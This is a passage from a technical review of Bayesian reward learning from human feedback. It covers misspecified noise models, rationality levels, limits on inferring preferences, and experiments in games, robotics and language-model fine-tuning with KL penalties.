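Suppose A is better, but B is longer and 60% of annotators choose it for that reason. A learner that assumes an error rate of 0.3 considers only two hypotheses, that people choose A 70% of the time because A is better or 30% of the time because B is. Annotators actually choose A 40% of the time, which is closer to the second hypothesis (a KL divergence of 0.02) than to the first (0.19). Starting from even prior odds, after a hundred labels, 60 of them for B, the odds are about 23 million to one in favour of the worse response. Prior odds of a million to one for A would only delay the mistake by about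 80 labels.

"Closest" here means best at predicting the labels, which may have little to do with how good the resulting policy is. It also doesn't mean numerically nearest. If the true frequency of labels favoring A is 0.72 and the only candidates are 0.5 and 0.9, the posterior concentrates on 0.5, although 0.9 is nearer to 0.72. This is because 28% of the labels go against A, and the 0.9 hypothesis assigns each of them a probability of only 0.1, which greatly lowers its likelihood.

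When two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle on either. Suppose the learner considers only the frequencies 0.4 and 0.6, but the true frequency is 0.5. Each label then multiplies or divides the odds between them by 1.5 with equal probability. The odds follow a random walk whose swings grow over time, so the learner can be nearly certain of 0.4 at one point and of 0.6 much later.

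A wrong likelihood is sometimes harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart find that a Bayesian regression that assumes Gaussian noise can still recover the right curve when the noise is not Gaussian. The closest model the regression can fit has the right average despite having the wrong noise, and the average is all the regression is meant to estimate. This gives some reassurance about methods like Dueling Posterior Sampling, which treats binary labels as if they had Gaussian noise. The reassurance does not extend to cases where annotators share a bias, because the bias changes the average.

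### Ten labels under different noise models

A wrong noise model can also mislead a learner on much smaller samples. Suppose six of ten labels favour A and the prior odds are even. If the true error rate is 0.3, the surplus of two labels gives odds of (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1, and a probability of 0.84 that A is better. A learner that assumes an error rate of 0.1 computes odds of 9², or 81 to 1, and a probability of 0.99.

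The split is evidence against the lower error rate. A six-to-four split has a probability of about 0.12 if the error rate is 0.3 and about 0.006 if it is 0.1. A learner that initially considered both rates equally likely would now assign 95% probability to the higher rate and put the probability that A is better at 0.85. Treating the error rate as another unknown corrects most of the error here, whereas a learner with a fixed rate of 0.1 cannot use this evidence.

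Errors that annotators share are harder to detect. Suppose that in 20% of pairs the worse response looks better to everyone, perhaps because it is more fluent, and that each annotator picks the better-looking response with probability 5/6. Any one annotator is still wrong 30% of the time, so an audit of individual annotators would confirm the assumed error rate. But the labels only show which response looks better, and that response is the better one in 80% of pairs.

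| Labels for A | Independent, error rate 0.1 | Independent, error rate 0.3 | Shared misjudgement in 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 8 of 10 | over 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 10 of 10 | over 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.80 |

If the misjudgement is shared, the probability that A is better cannot exceed 0.80, even with a thousand labels. A learner that treats ten unanimous judgements as independent estimates the chance of error at about 1 in 5,000, when it is really 1 in 5.

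### Reward scale, noise and sign

Some questions remain open even when the likelihood is right. Researchers often call β, the steepness of the Bradley-Terry curve, a person's rationality level, since a higher β means fewer mistakes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(r(B) − r(A)))).

The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward gap. A gap of 1 with β = 1 and a gap of 2 with β = 0.5 both give a probability of 0.73. Comparisons therefore cannot distinguish a person who cares a lot and answers carelessly from one who cares a little and answers carefully, so the relative probability of these two explanations in the posterior comes from the prior.

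Many developers set β to 1, which fixes the unit of reward. The choice doesn't change which response ranks highest, but it matters when the reward is combined with a term on another scale, such as a KL penalty. If the rewards are twice as large and the KL penalty stays the same, the trained policy will move further from the reference policy.

Using several kinds of feedback together helps in part. If a person gives both comparisons and demonstrations, and both depend on the same reward, the data can show that one kind is, say, three times as noisy as the other, but the overall scale is still undetermined.

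The formula also gives the same probabilities if β and every reward change sign. A person who reliably picks what they want therefore makes the same choices as a person with the opposite preferences who reliably picks what they don't want. Developers exclude the second case by assuming that β is positive, usually without saying so.

### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the sign problem is a special case of a much larger problem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, since a planner can ignore the reward and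 always act the same way. Knowing what the person would do in every situation therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

The usual remedy for too many explanations is a prior that favours simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward together. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very short once the behaviour is known:

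- the person wants nothing, and the planner just produces the behaviour;
- the person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and is perfectly rational;
- the person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and is perfectly anti-rational.

Each absurd explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, which any correct explanation must also contain. A sensible account of a human being must also specify how strong each bias is and explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. A simplicity prior would then assign a higher probability to an absurd explanation than to the sensible one. Even if it did not, reversing both the planner and the reward in the sensible account adds only a few instructions to the program, so the prior hardly distinguishes between what a person wants and the exact opposite.

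The parts of this argument differ in strength. The claim that any reward fits any behaviour is a theorem with a one-line proof. The claim about reversal needs only a programming language in which negation takes little code. The claim that a sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and within one person. The answer can also depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. If a language makes one account ten bits shorter than its reverse, the simplicity prior favours the shorter account by about a thousand to one, and no behaviour can change that ratio.

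In one example, Alice is playing poker and holds a very strong hand, while her opponent Bob bets with great confidence. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both explain why she called.

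Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. People routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what should count as a preference or a mistake, which no observation can establish. One modest example is that people choose what they prefer more often than what they don't, or equivalently that β is positive. This assumption rules out the reversed account but not the one in which every mistake is intentional.

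Collecting more kinds of feedback can help with mistakes that look intentional. If a chess player loses every game but says that she wanted to win, most people would trust her statement over her moves. But making a statement is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it as well. The statement helps only if the developer assumes that people describe their goals more reliably than they achieve them. That assumption seems reasonable for chess, but less so for value-laden questions on which people may have no settled view.

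### Small errors in the model of a demonstrator

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study how wrong a model of human behaviour can be before the reward inferred from demonstrations becomes useless, assuming unlimited data. The Boltzmann-rational model, the likelihood that Ramachandran and Amir used, is fairly robust to error. If the real person has some chance of taking every action and takes the best actions most often, the inferred reward has the correct optimal policies. For the reward to rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about β. A model that assumes the demonstrator is always optimal tolerates no error.

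None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. However, Skalse and Abate required an exact match, and they supposed that a small error in the discount factor would lead to similar policies.

Skalse and Abate (2024) test that supposition in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the functions rank all policies identically and 1 means they are opposites. They prove that with any error in the discount factor or the transitions, however small, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. They also show that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann-rational one, can guarantee a distance below 1 when the observed policy differs slightly from the one the model predicts.

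The result for discount factors follows from a known way to alter rewards without altering behaviour. Each state s is assigned a number Φ(s), and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for moving from s to s′. For a person with discount factor γ, these additions cancel along any path except for a term that depends only on the starting state. If the person's γ is 0.98 but the learner assumes 0.99, an extra −0.01Φ(s′) at each move does not cancel. This is a penalty of 1 for entering a state where Φ is 100, and a penalty of 100 where Φ is 10,000. The demonstrations do not limit the size of Φ, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

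A prior can provide that limit. The theorems describe the worst case over all reward functions, including ones with enormous values of Φ that few people would consider plausible. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of rewards might avoid the problem if the set still contains the true reward. The earlier paper gives a probabilistic version. If the true reward lies in some set of likely rewards with probability 1 − δ, the learner always picks from that set when it can, and the model of behaviour is robust on that set, then the inferred reward is right with probability at least 1 − δ. Neither paper examines how well a realistic prior would do, so the theorems don't show how often such large errors occur in practice.

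### Fitting a rationality level

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied the simplest way to improve the human model, which is to estimate β separately for each kind of feedback. They used demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, where the person chooses when a robot should halt. To estimate β, they gave the person a known reward and recorded how well the person's feedback matched it. Because the reward is known, its scale can't be confused with β.

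In simulated grid worlds, the learner computed an exact posterior over 1,000 candidate reward functions. Calibration fitted β using five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, and the learner then received five more about an unknown reward. When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted β led to much better policies than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true β.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options whose true rewards differ by 1. Under the true reward function, this choice has a probability of 0.27 if β = 1 but only 0.007 if β = 5, so with a high β a single mistake can nearly eliminate the true reward from the posterior. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is among the best-fitting candidates for any β, and a low value only makes the posterior concentrate more slowly. Ghosal and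 colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

This is consistent with the theorem that a wrong β is harmless, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and rewards that can be rescaled to absorb the error in β. With five answers and a fixed list of candidates, the rewards can hardly be rescaled, so overconfidence has its full effect.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β lowered the loss for short-sighted people and for people who overweight the most intense moments of an experience, but not for people who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Even where fitting β helped, a learner with a correct model of the bias often did far better, because β can capture how often people err but not in which direction.

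The best kind of feedback to request also depended on β. Demonstrations were the most informative when the simulated person was highly rational, and comparisons were when the person was noisy, even when both types of feedback had the same β. A demonstration is a choice among many options, so a careless one is likely to reveal little, while a comparison can limit the choice to two options that matter.

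In a small test with real people, seven participants each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. For each reward function, the researchers estimated β from the feedback on the other four. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. Because the study had only seven participants and one task, which was designed to make demonstrations hard, it is better evidence that fitting β helps than of how much it helps. Calibration also depends on people adopting a reward they are given, which is easier for coloured squares than for the qualities of a good essay.

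### What raters expect of the agent

A rationality level describes how reliably people pick the better clip, but does not specify what they mean by "better". The Bradley-Terry model, when applied to trajectories, usually assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people also consider what the agent is likely to do next. In its model, the chance that a rater prefers a clip depends on how good the clip's actions are if the agent afterwards behaves as the rater expects.

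Suppose a rater compares two clips, one ending in a safe state worth nothing and the other in a state from which the agent can win or lose the same amount. A rater who expects the agent to lose more than half the time will prefer the safe clip, even if a perfect agent would always win. A learner that assumes people judge only the rewards inside a clip would wrongly conclude that the safe step is valuable in itself.

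Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of such beliefs in a 7-by-7 grid with rewards of 200 at the goal, −200 at each of two cliff squares and −1 per step. The agent took random actions at a fixed rate, and a simulated rater labelled 100 trajectories using an assumed value for that rate, which could differ from the actual one. The table gives the average return after training.

| Rate the rater assumed | Agent's rate 0 | Agent's rate 0.1 | Agent's rate 0.3 | Agent's rate 0.5 |
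|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief gave the highest return in three of the four columns, though by a small margin at a rate of 0.3. At a rate of 0.1, a rater who wrongly assumed a flawless agent did better than an accurate one. Clumsy agents did worse when the rater assumed they were flawless, because they learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off.

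To test whether real people behave this way, the researchers recruited 259 participants online and showed them pairs of videos from a driving simulator. In each of 15 pairs, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, and both obeyed the law. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

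The groups differed overall (p = 0.033). The two groups that had watched a video also differed from each other (p = 0.015), with those who had seen the crash preferring cautious driving more. Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that in a random pair with one person from each video group, the person who had seen the crash was 31 percentage points more likely than the other to be the more cautious. The control group did not differ significantly from either video group.

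The result is evidence that what raters see of an agent can change their labels, but why this happens is less certain. Watching a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this particular car. However, GPT-4's scoring of the raters' written comments suggests that they rated the car's abilities lower. The study kept only the most confident answers, so it is also hard to tell how large the effect would be in an ordinary labelling project.

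A learner could treat the rater's expectations as another unknown with its own prior. It would then have to separate the effect of those expectations from that of the reward, since a preference for slow driving may come from a dislike of speed or from distrust of the driver. Dandekar and colleagues instead suggest telling raters about the agent's known limitations and regularly showing them how its latest version behaves.

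## Experiments in games and robotics, with simulated teachers and with people

Researchers have tested Bayesian learners by withholding feedback or adding errors to it. In most of these experiments, a program replaces the human teacher because it can give any amount of feedback at any error rate. Studies with people are rarer and much smaller.

### Comments on single actions

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues studied an agent that earns points in a game while a teacher sometimes says "right" or "wrong" about its last action. The traditional approach, reward shaping, converts these comments into extra points, so someone has to decide how many points a "right" is worth. The paper's algorithm, Advise, instead treats the comments as evidence about which action is optimal.

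Advise assumes that each comment agrees with the optimal policy with probability C, which the paper calls consistency. For an action in a given state, let Δ be the number of "right" comments minus the number of "wrong" ones. Starting from even odds, the probability that the action is optimal is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

This is the usual update for labels with an error rate of 1 − C. If each state has only one optimal action, the probability of action a is proportional to

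C^(Δ of a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions).

Each additional "right" therefore multiplies the odds of that action against any other by C/(1 − C), which is 4 when C is 0.8.

The agent also learns from the game's points using Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over the long-run value of every action in every state. To estimate the probability that each action is best, the agent draws values from these distributions many times and counts how often each action comes out highest. Advise multiplies these probabilities by those from the feedback and rescales the results to sum to one.

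Suppose four actions have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 of being best, judging by points alone. With C = 0.8, one "right" for the first action raises its probability to 0.31, and a second raises it to 0.64. With C = 0.55, the same two comments raise it only to 0.14.

The test games were a Pac-Man on a 5-by-5 grid, with two food pellets and one ghost, and a Frogger on a 4-by-4 grid, with two cars and two water hazards. Winning earned 500 points and losing cost 500. A person marked the best action in each state beforehand, and a program then commented on a fraction L of the agent's actions, with consistency C. Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three other ways of using the comments:

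- Action Biasing adds a bonus to an action's estimated value when the agent chooses.
- Control Sharing sometimes lets the feedback alone choose the action.
- Reward Shaping adds the bonus to the game's points.

The table gives the total reward over 300 episodes, first for Pac-Man and then for Frogger, on a scale where 0 is the reward Bayesian Q-learning earns without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible.

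| Method | L = 1, C = 1 | L = 0.1, C = 1 | L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | L = 1, C = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| Action Biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.33 / 0.05 |
| Control Sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 | −2.87 / −0.32 |
| Reward Shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 | −0.47 / 0.00 |

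Advise did best in six of the eight comparisons. Its main advantage was doing almost no harm when the comments were nearly worthless. At C = 0.55, a hundred comments on an optimal action contain about 55 "right" and 45 "wrong", which multiplies the action's odds by only about 7. The other three methods gave such comments far too much influence, and in Pac-Man they all did worse than an agent with no teacher.

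The comparison was somewhat unequal, because Advise received the true value of C while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. When Griffith and colleagues tried different bonuses for Action Biasing in Pac-Man, a bonus of 1,000 points helped at C = 0.8 but greatly reduced performance at C = 0.55, where the best bonus was zero. A developer would therefore need to know how reliable the teacher is to tune either method, but in Advise the setting C represents that reliability directly. The setting also carries over between games of different sizes. In a Frogger game with 33,360 labelled states, Advise improved on the baseline with no change to C, while the other methods, with their old settings, made almost no difference.

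Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong values of C. The true value was 0.8, and the program commented on half the actions. Assuming 0.55 removed nearly all the benefit, but the agent learned faster assuming 1.0 than assuming the correct value. Griffith and colleagues recommend using the closest available overestimate, whereas Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when setting a rationality level. The amount of feedback probably explains the difference. Griffith and colleagues' agent received comments throughout training, and the game's points could correct its mistakes, while Ghosal and colleagues' learner had only five answers. Griffith and colleagues warn that an overestimate can lead to a bad policy when feedback is very infrequent.

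### Sampling rewards for Atari games

Advise keeps a count for every action in every state, which is impossible when the state is a video game screen. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is also difficult at this scale, because computing the likelihood of one candidate reward function requires training an agent on it. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) avoids this training by using comparisons between recorded games. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the likelihood then depends only on the total reward that the candidate function assigns to each recording.

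The method first trains a neural network on the recordings, then freezes all of it except the last layer. The frozen part turns each screen s into a list of features φ(s), and the reward is w·φ(s), where only the weights w are unknown. Summing the features over a recording gives a vector Φ, which needs to be computed only once because w·Φ is the recording's total reward for any w. Markov chain Monte Carlo then samples w from the posterior. The prior is uniform over weights of a fixed total size, which sets the scale of the reward, since comparisons don't determine it.

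In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) developed this into Bayesian REX. With 12 recorded games and 64 features, scoring a new candidate reward function takes 768 multiplications. Drawing 100,000 samples from 66 comparisons took about five minutes on a laptop without using its graphics processor. The older approach needed more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor for a single sample, so 100,000 samples would take over a century.

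Both papers used the same 12 mediocre playthroughs of each of five Atari games and hid the score from the learner. The researchers compared all 66 possible pairs of playthroughs for each game, using the true scores to label them without error. They trained one agent on the posterior mean reward and another on the single most probable reward. T-REX, an earlier method, fits one reward function to the same comparisons.

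| Game | Best recording | T-REX | 2019, mean | 2019, most probable | 2020, mean | 2020, most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 879 | 1,843 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 393 | 420 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 450 | 570 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 967 | 571 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,438 | 1,440 | 1,119 | 961 |

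The agents usually outscored the best recording, but so did T-REX, which has no posterior. The Bayesian calculation made no consistent difference to how well the agents played. The results don't settle the argument between Ramachandran and Amir, who favour the mean, and Choi and Kim, who favour the most probable reward. The most probable reward did better in four of the five games in 2019 but in only two in 2020.

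The choice of features seems to matter as much as the inference. In the 2019 version, the features came from a network trained only to predict the comparisons. In some games the posterior was not very useful for ranking policies, and Brown and Niekum suspected that the features had overfitted. The 2020 version also trained the network on tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next screen or the action between two screens. Results improved greatly on Beam Rider but got worse on Space Invaders. In both versions the posterior covers only the last layer, so it doesn't include uncertainty about whether the features are the right ones.

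The posterior also gives developers a way to check a policy before they trust it. Brown and colleagues computed a policy's total reward under every w sampled from the posterior and took the 5th percentile as a cautious estimate. They then tested a policy that does nothing, which in Beam Rider keeps the game running for 99,994 steps without scoring. Its mean predicted reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best normal policy, apparently because many sampled rewards give a little credit for every step survived. A developer looking only at the mean would therefore have chosen the policy that does nothing. Its 5th percentile, however, was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the normal policy.

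In Breakout, the cautious estimate, the 5th percentile, was misleading at first. A policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 points, far more than any recording, but its 5th percentile was −370. A policy that never released the ball scored no points and had a 5th percentile of 1.0. Both behaved unlike anything in the recordings, and the posterior did not separate excellent unfamiliar play from useless play. Brown and colleagues then added one game from each policy, ranking the first above all the recordings and the second below them, which changed the 5th percentiles to 289 and −13.5, respectively. A low percentile is therefore better treated as a reason to ask a person to judge the policy than as proof that the policy is bad.

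Comparisons are sometimes less informative than demonstrations. In small grid worlds with more than five optimal demonstrations, ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning clearly outperformed Bayesian REX. With ranked but imperfect demonstrations, Bayesian REX always did better.

### Combining four kinds of feedback

People can also rate behaviour, demonstrate it or stop it. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, infer a single reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. Each kind has its own likelihood. Comparisons follow Bradley-Terry, and demonstrations follow the Boltzmann-rational model. A rating depends on where the total reward, plus noise, falls among a set of cut-off points. For stops, the probability that the person intervenes at a given moment is

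1 − exp(−λ × recent accumulated loss),

where the loss is how much worse the agent's actions were than the best available ones, and λ measures the person's impatience. Given the reward, the four kinds are assumed independent, so Bayes' rule multiplies their likelihoods together.

MAVRL approximates the posterior by variational inference. A neural network takes any state and action and returns a mean and a variance for the reward there. The inference is called "amortised" because the same network serves every state. The network is trained to make the observed feedback probable while keeping its output close to a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. A second network estimates long-run values, which the likelihoods for demonstrations and stops require, so the method does not have to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward. In grid worlds, MAVRL took under 5 seconds, compared with about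 155 seconds for Markov chain Monte Carlo, with comparable or better results.

The method is a little less purely Bayesian than this description suggests. Baur and colleagues tuned the strength of the pull towards the prior, trying values from 0.001 to 2. Their written objective also averages over each kind of label and then adds the averages, whereas Bayes' rule would sum over every label. Taken literally, it gives one demonstration as much weight as 64 comparisons.

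Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for about the best possible. With all four kinds of feedback, policies in three grid worlds scored 100, 100 and 95, while the best single kind scored 84, 95 and 78. However, the combination also had the most feedback. When every method received 64 pieces in total, using all four kinds was no better than the best single kind in the first grid (both scored 62) and worse in the other two (53 against 70, and 46 against 75), though some pairs of kinds did well with the same total.

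Baur and colleagues tested wrong settings by generating much noisier feedback than the model was set up for. For comparisons, the model used a steepness of β = 5, but the simulated person had β = 0.01. At a reward gap of 1, the probability of the right choice is 99.3% with β = 5 and 50.2% with β = 0.01. The table shows scores in two of the grids before and after the added noise, averaged over ten runs.

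| Corrupted feedback | Used alone, cliff grid | Used alone, sparse grid | With the other three, cliff grid | With the other three, sparse grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 80 → 20 | 100 → 90 | 100 → 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 95 → 10 | 100 → 38 | 100 → 50 |
| Ratings | 41 → 30 | 59 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Stops | 84 → 29 | 90 → 20 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 90 |

When one of the four kinds of feedback was corrupted, the other three made up for it, unless the corrupted kind was demonstrations. With all four corrupted, the scores were 43 and 50, about as low as when only the demonstrations were corrupted. Corrupted demonstrations probably did more harm because random comparisons contradict one another and partly cancel out, while each grid had only one demonstration, so nothing cancelled its errors. The demonstration's weight in the objective may have made this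 worse.

### Robots learning from people

When each answer takes a person's time, a posterior can also help choose which questions to ask. An early method by Sadigh and colleagues (2017) picks the comparison whose answer will remove the most probability from the learner's belief, before the belief is rescaled to total one. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features an engineer has chosen.

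This criterion has an odd flaw. If the two trajectories are identical, both answers have a probability of one half under every reward function. Either answer therefore removes half of the total, which is the most that any question can guarantee. After rescaling, though, the belief is exactly what it was before. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, choose questions by information gain instead:

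(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty if the reward were known).

The first term favours questions whose answer the learner can't predict, and the second favours questions the person will find easy. For two identical trajectories, both terms equal one bit, so the gain is zero.

Bıyık and colleagues also replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a prior over whole functions. It treats the rewards of any set of trajectories as jointly Gaussian, with a correlation that falls as their features become less alike. A label on one trajectory therefore shifts the belief about similar ones, without assuming that the reward is linear in the features. Comparisons can't determine a constant added to every reward, so the method fixes the reward of one arbitrary point at zero.

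One experiment compared three methods on a robot arm playing a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each of ten participants, aged 19 to 28, first gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9, which were hidden from the robot. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Every participant answered 50 comparisons in shuffled order, 15 for each method and 5 random ones to test the predictions. Afterwards the robot played the best shot according to each method, and the participant rated it from 1 to 9.

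| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, chosen questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |

Both of the first method's advantages were statistically significant (p < 0.05). The difference in predictions is small, since ten people answered five test questions each, and 0.74 and 0.62 correspond to 37 and 31 correct predictions out of 50. The ratings are stronger evidence. But the task was hard for the weighted sum, which always prefers an extreme speed or angle and so can never favour a target in the middle. In simulations where the true reward was a weighted sum, the weighted-sum model learned faster, although the Gaussian process eventually caught up. The Gaussian process also needs a lot of computation when there are many features, so an engineer still has to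 choose a few good ones.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that choosing questions by information gain can also waste them, because the aim is to learn every parameter of the reward, including ones that hardly affect behaviour. Their method compares pairs of reward functions drawn from the posterior and picks the question whose answer should leave those pairs in closest agreement about something that matters, such as how they rank trajectories. They report improvements of up to 85% over information gain when the reward had to transfer to a new setting.

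### Priors as soft constraints

Some work uses "prior" for something simpler than a distribution. In Verma and Metcalf's *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2022), PRIOR adds knowledge about the structure of the reward to ordinary reward learning. This knowledge acts as a soft constraint, so training penalises a reward function that breaks the expected structure but does not rule it out. The learned reward was better when the researchers expressed this knowledge in symbols, which are named facts about a scene, than in raw observations.

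Like a full prior, a soft constraint can reduce the number of labels a learner needs. But training still produces a single reward function, which can't be used to compute a 5th percentile for checking a suspicious policy or the information gain for choosing the next question.

The follow-up, *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), compares the method with others by how much feedback each needs to recover a reward. The labels come from a simulated labeller that uses hand-written reward functions. To test robustness, the researchers had it answer wrongly on 10%, 20% or 40% of comparisons.

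### The limits of simulated teachers

A simulated teacher usually makes the kind of mistakes that the learning algorithm assumes. In the main tests of Advise, the simulated teacher made independent errors at exactly the rate the algorithm assumed. Bıyık and colleagues' simulated humans followed the same noise formula as their learner, and Novoseller and colleagues also tested Dueling Posterior Sampling on preferences generated by a program. Such experiments can show that an algorithm performs its calculation well, but not whether the calculation works with feedback from people.

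Suppose a teacher gives correct comments in 80% of states and in the rest believes that a wrong action is best. Their overall consistency is 0.8, as Advise assumes. But after five "right" comments on one of those wrong actions, Advise computes odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of that action over any action without comments. A simulated teacher with independent errors would make five such mistakes in a row only once in 3,125 times, so experiments with simulated teachers of this kind would hardly ever show this failure.

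Tests with wrong settings cover only part of this gap. Baur and colleagues varied how noisy the feedback was but kept the errors random, and they acknowledge that real feedback may contain systematic biases. A labeller that errs on a fixed share of comparisons is more realistic in one respect, since it sometimes gets obvious cases wrong, but its errors aren't systematic either.

Simulations also remove practical difficulties. Griffith and colleagues assumed that every comment refers to the action just taken, although a person watching a fast game may react several moves late. When two actions were equally good, they penalized one slightly so that only one was optimal. In their equal-budget tests, Baur and colleagues selected settings by the policy's return under the true reward, which nobody can measure when the reward exists only in a person's mind.

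Studies with people can share some of these advantages. The mini-golf players had scored every target before the first question, and Ghosal and colleagues gave their participants a reward function to follow. Participants in both studies therefore had settled preferences to report, which people often lack on value-laden questions. They could still make mistakes, including on the five test questions in the mini-golf study, so even a perfect model of a player's scores might not have predicted every answer.

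## The pretrained language model as a prior

In the game and robot experiments, an engineer had to choose the prior. A language model already has one before reinforcement learning begins, because pretraining gives it a probability for every response it could write. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the usual KL penalty turns training into a Bayesian update of this prior. Developers also use the penalty to protect against errors in the reward model, but the evidence for that use is weaker.

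### The KL penalty as an update

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives to response y, and let r(y) be the reward model's score. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. (It is a different quantity from the rationality level, which researchers also write as β.) Both terms are averages over π, so they fit into one sum:

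J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The product π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π*. It has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood, and Z as the denominator.

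Suppose the reference policy gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and another a probability of 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1, respectively. The prior odds for the second answer are 1 to 9, and the update multiplies them by exp(1/β).

| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Probability of the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 |

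A neural network may not be able to represent π* exactly, so training minimizes KL(π‖π*) over the policies the network can represent. This makes training a form of variational inference. Korbak and colleagues point out that this view separates two kinds of failure, one in which π* does not describe what people want and one in which training does not get close to π*. A developer can also sample from a posterior without any training, most simply by discarding unacceptable responses and drawing again.

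### Why dropping the penalty reduces variety

Without the penalty, the optimal policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response, even if another scores almost as high. Suppose two good answers have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, and the reference policy makes them equally likely. With the penalty at β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes the first only about 1.1 times as likely as the second.

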